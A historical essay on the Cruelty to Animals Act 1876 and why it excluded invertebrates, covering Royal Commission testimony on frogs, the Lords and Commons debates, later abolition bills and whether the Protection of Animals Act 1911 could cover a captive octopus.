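- John Colam of the RSPCA handed in a bill whose main clauses protected "any animal" (question 1526).

Cleland's line would have left out frogs, while Hoggan's would have encouraged experimenters to use them. None of the four used the backbone as the test, although Henniker's bill, which the Commissioners already had, did.

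### Sensitivity and social rank

In *Science, sensitivity and the sociozoological scale*, Tarquin Holmes (2021) argues that claims made at the Commission about which species and breeds were sensitive reflected the speakers' assumptions about human society. He takes the term "sociozoological scale" from the sociologists Arnold Arluke and Clinton Sanders, who use it for the way societies rank people and animals together on a single scale. Holmes argues that the Victorian version drew on humanitarianism, class prejudice, scientific racism and the theory of evolution, and that it blurred the distinction between humans and animals even as people used it to rank them. He pays particular attention to Huxley and Hutton, who took opposing sides on the Commission.

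Hutton fits this description almost perfectly. In a note to the report he asked for dogs and cats to be exempt from experiments, partly because he believed that high intelligence and high sensibility went together. He added that such animals were liable to a heightened sensitivity "to which civilized man appears susceptible beyond the savage". This reasoning grouped pet cats with English gentlemen and treated much of humanity as less sensitive. Critics of vivisection who wanted the same exemption for horses reasoned similarly. They said that high-bred, carefully tended horses were extremely sensitive, as anyone could tell from their behaviour in a badly fitting harness, while cows and sheep were "far less sensitive".

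Physiologists and doctors ranked animals too. John Anthony, who had once assisted the anatomist Sir Charles Bell, said that one might fairly take intelligence as almost the measure of sensation (question 2598). William Rutherford of Edinburgh found it "wonderful what you may do to a sheep-dog" without the animal making any commotion (question 2871). A sheepdog is a working dog, so Holmes could cite that remark in support of his view. But Rutherford may only have been describing how sheepdogs behaved on his table, and a quiet dog may still be in pain.

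Other testimony fits less well. Pritchard, a veterinary surgeon who had performed thousands of operations on animals, said he had never detected any difference in sensation between their skin and a human being's, except that in some animals the knife had to go deeper to reach the sensitive part (question 846). Taylor thought a dog under strychnine suffered very much as a person would (questions 1202 and 1219). Lister could not see why a law should exclude dogs, cats and horses from experiments (question 4421). Klein's use of chloroform depended on how much trouble an animal could cause him, so a loud mongrel would have been more likely to receive it than a rabbit.

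The views on frogs are harder to explain on Holmes's account. Frogs certainly had no social standing, which may partly explain Lister's dismissal. But the witnesses who gave reasons for their views on frogs mostly cited physiological facts about body heat, blood supply and the action of drugs, and they drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. Social rank seems to explain the special pleading for dogs, cats and horses better than the disagreement about frogs. It may explain the treatment of invertebrates best of all, since no witness seems to have thought that worms or lobsters needed the kind of argument that frogs received.

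### What the Commissioners recommended

The Commissioners left open the question of who was right about frogs. They explained that most of them had no professional training and that they had not thought it their duty "to decide upon matters of differing professional opinion". Given the uncertainty, they urged those writing the rules to be wary of "too readily admitting convenient doctrines" and to insist on removing sensibility to pain "even in the case of cold-blooded animals".

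The "convenient doctrines" presumably included the idea that frogs hardly feel, and perhaps the claim that curare, a paralysing poison, was an anaesthetic. Klein had defended that claim for certain animals, but the Commissioners rejected it on Bernard's authority.

This was close to Huxley's own advice at Belfast, and it asked fairly little of scientists. Most physiologists already accepted anaesthetics in principle, and giving a frog chloroform unnecessarily would waste only a few minutes.

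Holmes had written about this settlement earlier, with the sociologist Carrie Friese. *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object* borrows a term from the sociology of science for something that groups with different aims can all work with without agreeing on what it means. Physiologists could go on cutting up anaesthetised dogs, and humanitarians could accept this because the dogs felt nothing. To reach this agreement, the Commission had to exclude the abolitionists at one extreme and Klein at the other. It also had to treat avoiding pain as an animal's only interest, which left out whether a dog has an interest in waking up again.

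The article treats the dispute as one among scientists, and among members of the same privileged class, as much as between scientists and their critics. The evidence on frogs supports this reading. The reading also fits Humphry's remark, which Holmes and Friese cite, that anaesthetics had increased the number of experiments by making physiologists less reluctant to do them.

If the law's only purpose is to remove pain, it covers an animal only if lawmakers believe the animal can feel pain, a consequence of this settlement that the two do not pursue. The Commissioners had made sure to include the frog. For animals below the frog, they had no expert testimony beyond asides like Humphry's.

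In places the Commissioners wrote as though the kind of animal made no difference. When one of them asked Darwin what he thought of inflicting unnecessary pain "upon any animal", he answered, "It deserves detestation and abhorrence" (question 4672). The Commissioners quoted the questioner's words "any animal" in their report as part of Darwin's opinion, and said that leading men of science appeared to share it fully. The Spectator, which Hutton edited, objected on 19 February 1876 that the report gave a most defective account of the drift of the evidence, and that the minutes contained a far stronger case for a law. Klein's evidence helps explain this objection. The magazine still welcomed the fact that such a mixed group had agreed on what to recommend.

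The Commissioners recommended a law under which nobody could experiment on living animals, for research or teaching, without a licence from the Home Secretary. Licence holders would have to avoid causing suffering where possible and otherwise minimise it. Inspectors would visit registered laboratories, and a scientist about to lose his licence could demand a public inquiry before a judge. The Commissioners rejected a complete ban because they thought scientists would evade it or move abroad, where the animals would be no better off.

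The outline did not limit "living animals" to vertebrates. The phrase "cold-blooded animals", read literally, also covers every invertebrate, although the Commissioners were almost certainly thinking of frogs. Under a law in those terms, Romanes would have needed a licence for his jellyfish and Foster for his snails.

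## How the 1876 Act came to exclude invertebrates

The government put its own bill before the House of Lords in May 1876, and Hansard's *Cruelty to Animals Bill* dates the second reading, the debate on a bill's general principle, to 22 May. Like the Commissioners' outline, the bill restricted painful experiments on "any living animal" without defining the phrase. The Commons excluded invertebrates during a late-night argument about frogs, a few days before the bill became law on 15 August.

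### A jellyfish in the House of Lords

The Earl of Carnarvon, the Colonial Secretary, had charge of the bill in the House of Lords, which went through it clause by clause on 20 June. According to Hansard, when the Lords reached the main restrictions, the Duke of Somerset asked whether a jellyfish was a living animal. He said that farmers were always experimenting on insects and other small creatures, and that the House had better define its terms or it would pass a law that nobody could understand.

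Carnarvon advised the Lords not to try to define "any living animal". The General Medical Council, which regulated doctors, had spent half a day attempting it, given up "in despair" and recommended leaving the phrase undefined.

His account does not establish which word the Council had been unable to define. The Earl of Kimberley suggested dropping "living", since nobody performed vivisection on dead animals. Carnarvon replied that this was less clear than it seemed, because some animals still showed signs of sensation after their heads were cut off. Turner, the Edinburgh anatomist, had raised the same difficulty with the Royal Commission. So the doctors may have spent part of their half day discussing when an animal stops being alive, rather than which creatures count as animals.

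Somerset then appealed to Viscount Cardwell, who had chaired the Commission. Cardwell said that the Commissioners had not been at all perplexed and that the question was a red herring. Somerset said he hoped magistrates could manage what the Council and Parliament could not, or a farmer who destroyed a wasps' nest might be in trouble. Lord Winmarleigh, another Commissioner, pointed out that destroying a nest was not an experiment.

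Somerset disliked the whole bill. Later in the debate he said it smacked of hypocrisy to pay doctors for knowledge gained from experiments and then legislate against the experiments. He raised the jellyfish mainly to make the bill look silly. A better answer than the ones he received was that the bill restricted only experiments "calculated to give pain". If a jellyfish feels nothing, a naturalist who cut one up would commit no offence, whether or not it counted as an animal. The harder cases were creatures that might feel something, because a magistrate would have had to decide whether they did.

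Lord Henniker, whose 1875 bill had been limited to vertebrates, spoke that evening about curare and veterinary colleges but did not suggest the same limit to Somerset. Lord Coleridge, who had supported Henniker's bill, said that long-drawn agony "even in the meanest of God's creatures" was no subject for jokes. He also warned the Lords that many people would treat whatever they passed as settling the question, because most men preferred to leave things alone.

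The bill had allowed experiments only for discoveries useful in saving or prolonging human life or relieving human suffering. Cardwell's amendment, the only important change to these purposes that day, added the advancement of physiological knowledge, and Carnarvon accepted it. The Lords passed the bill on 27 June. According to Hansard, the Earl of Shaftesbury, who spoke for many opponents of vivisection, called it "an imperfect measure" but thought it "a marvel that they had obtained so much". At that point the bill still covered every living animal.

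### The doctors lobby the Home Secretary

In the Lords, the medical profession's supporters had complained mostly about inspectors and having to register the places where experiments took place. On Monday 10 July, the doctors sent a deputation to the Home Office to put their complaints to Cross, the Home Secretary, who was to take the bill through the Commons. Ernest Hart, a member of the deputation, was proud of a memorial with at least two thousand signatures, which he said had taken three or four days to collect. The Spectator was unimpressed, because the British Medical Association had nearly seven thousand members and had sent each of them a copy with a return address printed on the back.

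The deputation evidently raised the bill's effect on worms and insects. On 15 July, The Spectator complained that the doctors gained more "rhetorical capital" from these creatures than they could ever gain scientifically from the freedom to vivisect them. It added that the physician Sir William Jenner knew well that nobody would object to leaving all invertebrates out of the bill.

This summary of what the doctors said is hostile, but it is good evidence of what their opponents were prepared to give up. Four weeks before the Commons voted, Hutton's magazine had conceded that invertebrates could be left unprotected, describing them as incapable of real suffering.

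Cross told another deputation on 21 July that he hoped to settle the matter quickly, but The Spectator reported on 29 July that there was still no sign of how. The session was nearing its end, and any bill that had not passed by then would be lost, so opponents could defeat it by prolonging the debate.

### Cross gives up the cold-blooded animals

Cross moved the second reading in the Commons on Wednesday 9 August and announced several changes. He would be able to license eminent men to work in their own homes without registering the homes. Experimenters would need a special certificate for dogs and cats only if they did not use an anaesthetic. Nobody could prosecute a licence holder without the Home Secretary's agreement. Finally, according to Hansard, the bill would not apply to "low-class animals—invertebrate and cold-blooded animals". He maintained that the government had not given up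 a single principle.

Cross's phrase did not need to mention invertebrates separately, since they are cold-blooded too. Lyon Playfair, the chemist who had introduced the scientists' bill in 1875, explained that the law would cover mammals and birds but leave out reptiles, amphibians and fish.

Playfair was the only member who defended this at any length. He said that recent physiology gave strong reason to believe that cold-blooded animals had much less sensibility than warm-blooded ones, though he admitted that nobody could prove the lower animals felt no pain at all. He thought a sensitive creature could not pull on a line the way a hooked salmon does. Without some assurance of this kind, he said, common practices such as baiting a hook with a live frog would be intolerably cruel. He also said that a sea anemone clutches its prey as eagerly as an intelligent animal would, but that there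 was no reason to believe it had more feeling than a sensitive plant.

The argument from the salmon has some merit, though a fish trying to escape a predator might well keep pulling despite pain. The argument from fishing, that frogs do not suffer much because otherwise people would be doing something dreadful to them, is much weaker, since people have often done dreadful things.

Playfair's best-remembered point was a joke about invertebrates. He said that under the original wording, a naturalist on a seaside holiday could not have experimented on a limpet without obeying all the bill's provisions, and that it was absurd to have "a great officer of State charged to protect jelly fish and limpets". This was an argument for excluding invertebrates, but Playfair used it to defend a clause that also excluded frogs, the most common laboratory animal.

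Playfair's own bill of 1875 probably covered invertebrates such as limpets, so the same joke applied to it. Darwin's papers include an unsigned comparison, reproduced by Darwin Online, of the 1876 Act with a bill whose terms match Playfair's. According to the comparison, the bill "presumably applies to invertebrate animals". That makes it less likely that the missing definition in Playfair's bill, which Burdon Sanderson had mentioned to Darwin, stopped at vertebrates.

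W. E. Forster, a Liberal MP who had sat on the Royal Commission, spoke next and said he hoped the government would not use the words "cold-blooded". He said that nine-tenths of all experiments were reportedly on frogs, and that the authorities who came before the Commission had "most distinctly declined to say that frogs did not feel pain". He also believed that ordinary anaesthetics had no effect on frogs, so they were probably worse off than other animals. He was wrong about this, or at least exaggerating, since the Dublin surgeon McDonnell had told the Commission that he always anaesthetised his frogs. But this did not affect Forster's main point, which was that the Commissioners had wanted the law to protect cold-blooded animals and Cross was proposing to leave them out.

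Forster said nothing on behalf of invertebrates, and nobody else spoke up for them specifically. The closest thing to an objection came from a member named Holt, who had a bill of his own to ban painful experiments. He said that every concession had gone to the doctors and had made the bill worse, and that 146,889 people had petitioned Parliament to prohibit vivisection, while only 1,520 had petitioned to restrict it. But most of his speech attacked the licensing system and what he saw as the Commission's bias towards physiologists, and his examples of cruelty were mainly experiments on dogs, cats and monkeys.

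Dr Ward, the MP for Galway, had put down a motion to reject the bill. He withdrew it because Cross's amendments had removed almost all of the profession's objections. The Commons gave the bill its second reading without a vote.

### The vote of 11 August

The Commons went through the clauses of the vivisection bill on Friday 11 August and finished at three o'clock, evidently in the morning. According to Hansard, they had also planned a debate on the massacres in Bulgaria for that day. The digitised report of the committee omits most speakers' names but identifies the members who moved the main amendments.

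Robert Lowe, the MP for the University of London, wanted to let physicians and surgeons experiment without a licence, but he lost by 82 votes to 27. Another member, Whalley, tried to stop the proceedings, arguing that it was too late in the session for such an important bill.

Near the end of the sitting, Cross brought up the clause he had promised, which reads in Hansard, "This Act shall not apply to cold-blooded animals". He had dropped the word "invertebrate", presumably because "cold-blooded" already covered it. A member objected that the clause would exclude nine-tenths of the animals on which scientists experimented. This was probably Forster, who had used the same figure on Wednesday. A motion to break off the committee's work failed. Forster then moved to replace "cold-blooded" with "invertebrate".

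The committee voted 57 to 20 to remove the word "cold-blooded" from the clause. One member complained that this broke an understanding between the Home Secretary and the medical men, who he said would never have accepted the bill if they had known. The committee then agreed to the amended clause without another counted vote.

This vote settled the boundary, but members were not choosing whether to protect invertebrates, because both versions of the clause left them out. The 57 voted to keep frogs, fish and reptiles in the bill, against the wishes of the physiologists, and they won. A member who thought that lobsters deserved protection would have had to settle for voting with Forster, and no one proposed deleting the clause.

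After the vote, Lowe moved a clause to punish anyone who cruelly abused or tortured "any animal" outside an experiment. On Wednesday he had called it absurd that a scientist who tortured a monkey to benefit mankind would break the new law, while a man who did the same thing for amusement would not. His clause would have closed that gap and much of the gap in general cruelty law that had troubled the Lords in 1874. The government side opposed it as outside the purpose of the bill, and it failed by 51 votes to 22. The clause would not have helped invertebrates, because the committee had just agreed that nothing in the Act applied to them.

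According to Hansard, the Commons passed the bill on Saturday. The Lords then had at most three days to approve the changes before royal assent on the 15th. They evidently left Forster's word unchanged, since it appears in the Act.

### Was there an understanding?

The Spectator's issue dated that Saturday supports the member who complained. It reported that the government had made "a compromise with the men of science". The physiologists had wanted to experiment in their own houses, to be free from prosecutions that the Home Secretary had not ordered, and "to have frogs surrendered to their discretion". Cross gave way because the bill could not pass unless they agreed not to talk it out. The issue must have gone to press before the result of the vote was known, because it still described protection for the "unhappy frogs" as possible.

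Remarks in the debate also support this. Cross said he had consulted many people about his concessions. Playfair said that the physiologists wanted the bill to pass if the Commons adopted the amendments, and the first amendment he discussed was the limit to warm-blooded animals. Ward dropped his opposition because of the amendments.

None of this shows that the physiologists made the frogs a condition of their support. The Spectator did not claim access to the negotiations, and the doctors had complained far more loudly about inspection and registered houses. The medical journals for August 1876 would be the place to look for the doctors' account.

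It is also not clear that Cross broke his word. He had promised to propose an exemption for cold-blooded animals, and he did. Forster had warned the House on Wednesday that he would object. But Cross's side won the other two divisions that night with 82 and 51 votes, while his own clause as drafted got only 20, so he seems not to have pressed his supporters very hard. Hansard gives only the totals. If the division list names Cross among the 20, that would clear him of the worst suspicion.

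*The Vivisection Debate*, The Spectator's leading article that week, explains why the frogs mattered so much to the critics. It estimated that scientists used a dozen or perhaps twenty frogs for every rabbit or dog. According to the evidence before the Commission, only one laboratory in Dublin and one in Manchester ever gave frogs an anaesthetic. Cross was therefore exempting the one animal towards which English physiologists had more or less admitted being careless. The magazine called this the most needless of his concessions and would have preferred the bill to be dropped for a year. About invertebrates it said, "we should make no complaint".

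### What the Act required

According to its preamble, the *Cruelty to Animals Act* extended the law on animal cruelty to cover live animals subjected to experiments "calculated to inflict pain". The Act banned these experiments unless scientists met the conditions it listed.

The Home Secretary could attach conditions to a scientist's licence or revoke it. Hamilton says a licence lasted one year, which may describe the practice, but the Act let the Home Secretary choose any period. The president of one of eleven scientific or medical bodies, such as the Royal Society, had to sign the application, and so did a professor, unless the applicant was a professor of a relevant subject. The experiment had to aim at new physiological knowledge, or new knowledge that would help to save life or relieve suffering.

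Other conditions applied during and after the experiment, but a scientist could escape most of them with a certificate signed by the same kinds of people. The text in the Irish Statute Book sets out these rules and exceptions:

| Rule | What a certificate had to state to lift it |
|---|---|
| The animal must be under an anaesthetic throughout | Insensibility would necessarily frustrate the object of the experiment |
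| If pain is likely to continue, or the animal is seriously injured, kill it before it wakes | Killing it would frustrate the object; the scientist must then kill it as soon as the object is attained |
| No experiments to illustrate lectures | The demonstration is absolutely necessary for instruction; the anaesthetic is still compulsory |
| No experiments merely to test an earlier discovery | The test is absolutely necessary to advance knowledge |
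| No experiments to gain manual skill | No exception |
| No exhibitions to the general public | No exception |

A certificate took effect a week after the scientist sent a copy to the Home Secretary, who could disallow it at any time. Every place used for teaching had to be registered, which opened it to inspection. The Home Secretary decided whether places used for research had to be registered, as Cross had promised. A first offence carried a fine of up to £50, and a later one a fine of up to £100 or three months in prison.

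Holt had objected on 9 August that the bill placed physiologists under restrictions by licence and then released them by certificate. He had a point, because with the right signatures a scientist could cut open a conscious rabbit and keep it alive afterwards for as long as the experiment required. Hamilton records that opponents later called the Act the "Vivisector's Charter". But an official could now learn of such an experiment in advance and stop it.

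The Act set no such limits for invertebrates. A lecturer could dissect a conscious lobster in front of a paying audience, give it curare to keep it still, and do it again the next evening to improve his technique. The older cruelty law would not have protected the lobster either, unless a court accepted that it was a domestic animal.

### An aristocracy of animals

The Act also gave some vertebrates more protection than others. A scientist who wanted to experiment on a dog or cat without an anaesthetic needed a certificate stating, in addition to the usual reasons, that only an animal similar in constitution and habits to a dog or cat would serve and that no other animal was available. A separate version of the rule applied to horses, asses and mules.

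The government's original clause would have banned painful experiments on dogs and cats outright. In the Lords on 20 June, the Earl of Harrowby moved to add horses, asses and mules, and the House agreed with no recorded argument. The Earl of Airlie objected to the whole clause because he could not weigh dogs and cats against the lives of men, women and children. Carnarvon offered certificates as a compromise. He defended the special treatment of dogs and cats by saying that the Lords must look "more to public sentiment than to strict logic". He said that the dog was the companion and friend of man, that the cat was a household pet, and that both were highly susceptible to pain. He also told the House about a physiologist who had been haunted for months by an operation on such an animal.

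On 1 July the Spectator gave a different reason, arguing that domesticated animals trust people, so experimenting on them was a kind of treachery and worse than mere cruelty. It also quoted the *Medical Press* as saying that excluding these animals would end "two-thirds of the vivisection practised" in the country. This is hard to reconcile with Forster's claim that nine-tenths of experiments were on frogs. The two sides may have been counting different things, or both figures may have been guesses.

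In the Commons committee, a member protested that the clause "established an aristocracy of animals". He asked what right members had to judge the animals and prefer one to another. Another member replied that the five protected animals were the most intelligent and therefore the most sensitive to pain, and that the clause protected them only from experiments without anaesthetics.

That answer was accurate for dogs and cats but, on the wording of the Act, not for horses, asses or mules. Section 5 requires the certificate for any experiment on these three that is "calculated to give pain", not only for those done "without anaesthetics", and elsewhere the Act uses "calculated to give pain" for experiments under anaesthetic too. So a scientist needed the certificate to operate on an unconscious mule but not on an unconscious dog. This was probably an accident, since Cross had spoken only of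 dogs and cats when he promised to relax the clause, and the drafters seem to have left the rest as the Lords had passed it.

The claim about intelligence was a weak defence because it did not explain why the clause included mules but left out monkeys, on which David Ferrier had experimented. Hutton had made a similar argument for dogs and cats in his note to the Commission's report. Carnarvon's appeal to public sentiment explains the clause's list much better, since Victorians lived or worked with all five animals.

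### The reasons on record

Members of Parliament gave several reasons for excluding invertebrates, most of them in passing. Somerset and Playfair thought a law on jellyfish would be ridiculous. Playfair also had a reasonable worry about naturalists at the seaside, because the Home Secretary's power to block prosecutions protected only people with licences. Anyone could have taken an unlicensed holidaymaker to court for cutting up a limpet, and he would have had to argue there that limpets feel no pain. He would probably have won, but a clear exemption prevented such prosecutions.

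Cross gave no reason beyond the phrase "low-class animals". Forster gave reasons for striking out "cold-blooded", but Hansard records none for his choice of "invertebrate". He may have taken the word from Henniker's bill, which the Commission had printed. A simpler explanation is that he took it from Cross, who had named "invertebrate and cold-blooded animals" two days earlier. Forster struck out "cold-blooded", the only part of that phrase he had objected to, and put back "invertebrate".

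Some members of Parliament probably believed that invertebrates could not feel pain, but two of the main speakers on 9 August talked as though crabs and lobsters could. Lowe said that cooks put crabs into cold water and gradually boiled them alive, and listed this among the "terrible cruelties" of the kitchen. Playfair made the same complaint about lobsters, counting it among "wholesale and wanton acts of cruelty", and said that physiologists would drive out any colleague who showed such a reckless disregard of animal suffering. A few minutes later he defended a clause that would leave physiologists free to do what they liked to lobsters. Both men were trying to show that scientists were no worse than cooks, so they may not have meant these remarks very seriously. Nobody mentioned crabs or lobsters in the committee's report on Friday night, and no one seems to have mentioned octopuses at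 all.

There is also little evidence that physiologists fought for the right to experiment on invertebrates. Foster's work on snails and Romanes's on jellyfish benefited from the exemption, but according to The Spectator, the physiologists' demand was for frogs. The doctors complained about worms and insects in July, and their opponents conceded the point within days.

Playfair's argument that cold-blooded animals feel much less than warm-blooded ones applied to frogs as much as to lobsters. Once the Commons had refused to act on it for frogs, it could not justify excluding only invertebrates. The remaining reason for the distinction was The Spectator's. It thought it hardly conceivable that "creatures without a nervous system" could feel pain, whereas a frog had a complete system of sensitive nerves. But zoologists had known since Cuvier's day at the latest that lobsters, insects and octopuses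 also have nervous systems.

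## Attempts to change the boundary, 1877 to 1965

Critics of vivisection began trying to replace the 1876 Act within a year. They wanted to ban painful experiments, but their bills still protected only vertebrates. General cruelty law developed separately, and in 1911 Parliament defined "animal" in that law broadly enough, arguably, to cover a captive octopus.

### The abolition bills

In May 1877 James Holt, who had complained the previous August that every concession went to the doctors, moved the second reading of a new bill. His 1876 bill would have banned experiments that caused pain or disease "in any animal". According to Hansard, the new one would have banned them "in any vertebrate animal", unless the aim was to treat the animal itself. Another clause would have made it an offence to "cruelly torture or wantonly or barbarously injure any vertebrate animal". This would have extended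 general cruelty law to wild animals, which the Lords had failed to do in 1874, and so made acts such as roasting rats an offence.

Holt did not explain why he had added the word "vertebrate". He told the Commons that he expected objections to the cruelty clause to relate "merely to details". Dr Cameron, a Glasgow MP who moved to reject the bill, presumed that Holt had rewritten it because *The Times* had ridiculed the earlier version, but the ridicule concerned an exemption for operations on farm animals. Holt may simply have copied the boundary from the 1876 Act, since he said he had taken the bill's provisions for administering the law from that Act "with slight alteration".

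Another opponent, Forsyth, pointed out that "vertebrate" covered people, birds, reptiles and fish but left out "the whole insect world", and he asked why Holt had excluded the beetle. He quoted Shakespeare's lines about a beetle underfoot feeling as great a pang as a dying giant. In the same speech he defended the 1876 Act, which also excluded the beetle. The next speaker did not take up the point, and the bill never became law.

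Lord Truro brought a similar bill to the Lords in July 1879. He said it would extend cruelty law to "all animals whatever", but Earl Beauchamp, who opposed it for the government, noted that it covered only "vertebrated" animals. According to Hansard, Beauchamp said there was "something halfhearted in stopping short in that way". None of the six peers who spoke after him mentioned invertebrates. The Earl of Shaftesbury argued that animals were God's creatures as much as people were, which should also apply to invertebrates, but the animals he described were dogs. The Lords rejected the bill by 97 votes to 16. Lord Henniker, whose own bill had introduced the vertebrate boundary in 1875, voted with the majority.

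The third attempt to reach a debate on its principle was R. T. Reid's Vivisection Abolition Bill, which the Commons discussed on 4 April 1883. Hansard does not print the bill, but two of its opponents described its scope in the same way. Cartwright, the MP for Oxfordshire, said a clause, he thought the eighth, excluded invertebrates. Lyon Playfair said the bill would abolish all experiments "on vertebrate animals" for physiology, medicine or science. He added that because man is a vertebrate, a doctor who gave a patient castor oil to see whether it worked would commit a crime.

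Cartwright used the exclusion of invertebrates to argue against Reid. He said Reid could only be leaving them out because he thought them less sensitive, and could only know this from physiologists. But Reid had said he would not follow the medical profession even if all of it called vivisection beneficial. Cartwright asked why Reid believed physiologists about which animals feel pain but disbelieved them about everything else.

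Reid could have answered that whether a lobster can suffer is a question of fact, while whether people may make an animal suffer for the sake of medicine is a moral question, so he could consistently trust physiologists on the first and not on the second. Neither he nor his supporter George Russell said this. The harder problem for Reid was that physiologists had not settled the facts. The Royal Commission had heard them disagree about frogs and had barely asked them about anything lower. Playfair told the House that day that, apart from the human brain, a "continuous chain" with "slowly diminishing links" ran from man to the lowest animal. He said this to show that experiments on animals can teach doctors about people, but such a chain gives no reason to limit protection to vertebrates. The debate ran out of time, and the House adjourned without voting on the bill.

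Forsyth, Beauchamp and Cartwright all raised invertebrates to defeat a bill, and none of them proposed to protect any. The Duke of Somerset had used the jellyfish in 1876 to mock a bill that covered every living animal, while these later opponents used the beetle against bills that left invertebrates out. The abolitionists therefore had good reason to keep the word "vertebrate". It exposed them to a charge of inconsistency, but dropping it would have revived Playfair's objection about the naturalist and his limpet. That this was their motive is a guess, and some of them may simply have agreed with The Spectator that invertebrates could not feel pain.

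The boundary also limited the information Parliament received. Both sides argued from the official returns of licensed experiments. Carnarvon told the Lords in 1879 that scientists had performed 481 experiments the year before, of which only 16 might have caused pain, and Playfair told the Commons that 10 out of 300 had been painful in 1882. These figures left out experiments on invertebrates, which scientists did not have to report. The lack of such figures had been one reason for the Royal Commission of 1875, and the government still had none for invertebrates.

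### Cruelty to captive animals

Reid's bill, unlike Holt's and Truro's, did nothing about ordinary cruelty to wild animals. When Playfair pointed this out, Reid interrupted to say that such cruelty was already a crime. Playfair corrected him, since the law still covered only domestic animals.

Another bill had touched on this gap a month earlier. Anderson, an MP for Glasgow, wanted to ban the shooting of pigeons released from traps, and he included a clause to protect "animals in menageries, dancing bears, and such like", as Hansard's *Commons Chamber* records. Lord Walsingham objected that the clause would stop stag-hunting, because hunts kept captive stags to release and chase. Anderson told the Commons on 7 March that he was willing to change the clause or drop it.

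Seventeen years later Parliament passed an Act on the same subject, the *Wild Animals in Captivity Protection Act* (1900). The Act made it an offence to cause unnecessary suffering to a captive animal, or to "cruelly abuse, infuriate, tease, or terrify it". The maximum penalty was three months in prison. The Act defined "animal" as "any bird, beast, fish, or reptile" that the Acts of 1849 and 1854 did not already cover.

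This was roughly a list of vertebrates in everyday words. It did not mention frogs, so a court would have had to call a frog a reptile or a beast to protect it. An octopus would hardly have counted as a beast. Someone might have argued that a lobster was a fish because people call it shellfish, but a prosecution on that basis would have been risky. Parliament had drawn nearly the same boundary as in 1876 without using the word "vertebrate".

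The *Protection of Animals Act 1911* replaced this list. The Act, which UK Parliament's *Protection of Animals Act 1911* (1911) sets out in full, combined the older cruelty laws for England, Wales and Ireland into one and repealed those of 1849, 1854 and 1900. It remained the main cruelty law in England and Wales until 2006. Section 15 defined "animal" as "any domestic or captive animal" and then explained each half:

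- A domestic animal was a horse, dog, cat, fowl or other listed animal, or "any other animal of whatsoever kind or species, and whether a quadruped or not", that was tame or that people had tamed enough "to serve some purpose for the use of man".
- A captive animal was any other animal, again of any kind or species and with any number of feet, that was "in captivity, or confinement". The definition added the words "including any bird, fish, or reptile", and it also covered an animal that somebody had maimed or restrained to stop it escaping.

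The phrase about kinds, species and quadrupeds came, with slight changes, from the 1854 Act, where it had applied only to domestic animals. The drafters of the 1911 Act also applied it to captive animals, and the birds, fish and reptiles listed in the 1900 Act became examples of the animals covered. Parliament may not have meant to protect any new kind of animal, since much of the 1911 Act's purpose was to tidy up existing law, but the new wording did not exclude invertebrates.

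### Could the 1911 Act protect an octopus?

On a plain reading, an octopus in an aquarium was an animal "of whatsoever kind or species" in captivity. *Detailed Discussion of the Offences of Cruelty to Domestic and Captive Animals* (Bates, 2002), a commentary on English law, supports this reading in general terms. Bates notes that most of the offences required proof of unnecessary suffering, and concludes that the Act appears to protect any animal that science shows can suffer in this way. His discussion of which animals the Act covered does not mention octopuses or lobsters, and the cases he cites there concern cats, a camel, a stag, a rabbit and a fox.

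Section 22 of the 1876 Act excluded all invertebrates. But if Bates is right, a prosecutor under the 1911 Act could call an expert to testify that octopuses feel pain, and the magistrates would decide whether to believe it. New evidence could therefore change which animals the 1911 Act protected in practice without any change to its wording.

A defence lawyer would have had two replies. The first was *ejusdem generis*, the rule that Viscount Portman had relied on in 1874. Birds, fish and reptiles are all vertebrates, so "whatsoever kind or species" might have meant any kind of vertebrate. This argument is not very strong, because "including" normally introduces examples, not limits. The domestic animals in the Act's other list were also all vertebrates, and a court applying the rule there would have had to ignore how broad "any other animal" plainly is.

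The other reply was that the Act mostly restated older law, which had protected only birds, beasts, fish and reptiles among captive animals. The courts did use earlier law to interpret the Act, as in *Rowley v Murphy* (1964). A hunted stag had jumped a fence onto a road and fallen under a stationary vehicle. Men dragged it out and took it to a nearby enclosure, where the master of the hunt cut its throat. The chairman of the League Against Cruel Sports prosecuted him for cruelly terrifying a captive animal. Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, admitted that the words of the 1911 Act tended to support the view that the stag was captive once the men had caught it. But the earlier legislation influenced him, and he held that captivity required "some period of time during which acts of dominion are exercised over the animal". Bates criticises this reading as very restrictive. A judge who was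 willing to narrow "captive" by looking at earlier Acts might have narrowed "animal" in the same way.

Even on the wide reading, *Rowley v Murphy* also affects how far the Act could have helped invertebrates. The table applies the Act's wording and that decision to some likely cases.

| Case | Was the animal captive? | Main remaining difficulty for a prosecutor |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus kept for months in an aquarium | Yes | Proving that it suffered |
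| Lobster just hauled up in a pot | Probably not | No offence unless it was captive |
| Lobster kept in a fishmonger's tank, then boiled alive | Probably | Showing that the suffering was unnecessary, because the Act otherwise exempted killing for food |
| Crab pulled apart by a child on a beach | Probably not | No offence unless it was captive |
| Octopus kept in a laboratory and cut open while conscious | Yes | The defence that research made the suffering necessary |

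Section 1(3) of the 1911 Act protected "any act lawfully done under the Cruelty to Animals Act, 1876". A physiologist with a licence could therefore experiment on a frog, within the terms of the licence, without risking prosecution for cruelty. This protection did not cover an experiment on an octopus, because the 1876 Act did not apply to octopuses. Nor could the physiologist rely on the rule that nobody could prosecute a licence holder without the Home Secretary's agreement, since that rule concerned prosecutions under the 1876 Act.

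On the wide reading, because research law excluded invertebrates, experiments on them were still subject to general cruelty law. A physiologist who cut up a conscious octopus might have had to persuade magistrates that the suffering was necessary, a question that the licensing system was meant to remove from the courts. In practice the risk was probably small. Somebody would have had to learn of the experiment, pay for a prosecution and prove that an octopus could suffer, and magistrates would probably have been reluctant to convict a scientist for something that Parliament had chosen not to regulate. But someone who mistreated a captive octopus for amusement would have had a much weaker defence.

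### The second Royal Commission and the campaign for dogs

While Parliament was rewriting cruelty law, a second Royal Commission, appointed in 1906, was reviewing the law on experiments. Papers Past's *Ethics of Vivisection* (1912), a London report in a New Zealand newspaper, attributes the Commission's long delay partly to the deaths of two of its ten members, Lord Selby and a Mr Tomkinson. The Royal Commission on Vivisection (1912) published its final report with Abel John Ram as chairman.

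All eight remaining members signed, three of them with reservations. According to The Spectator (1912), the Home Office had the power to carry out everything they jointly recommended without Parliament. They therefore did not jointly recommend protecting invertebrates, because only Parliament could change section 22.

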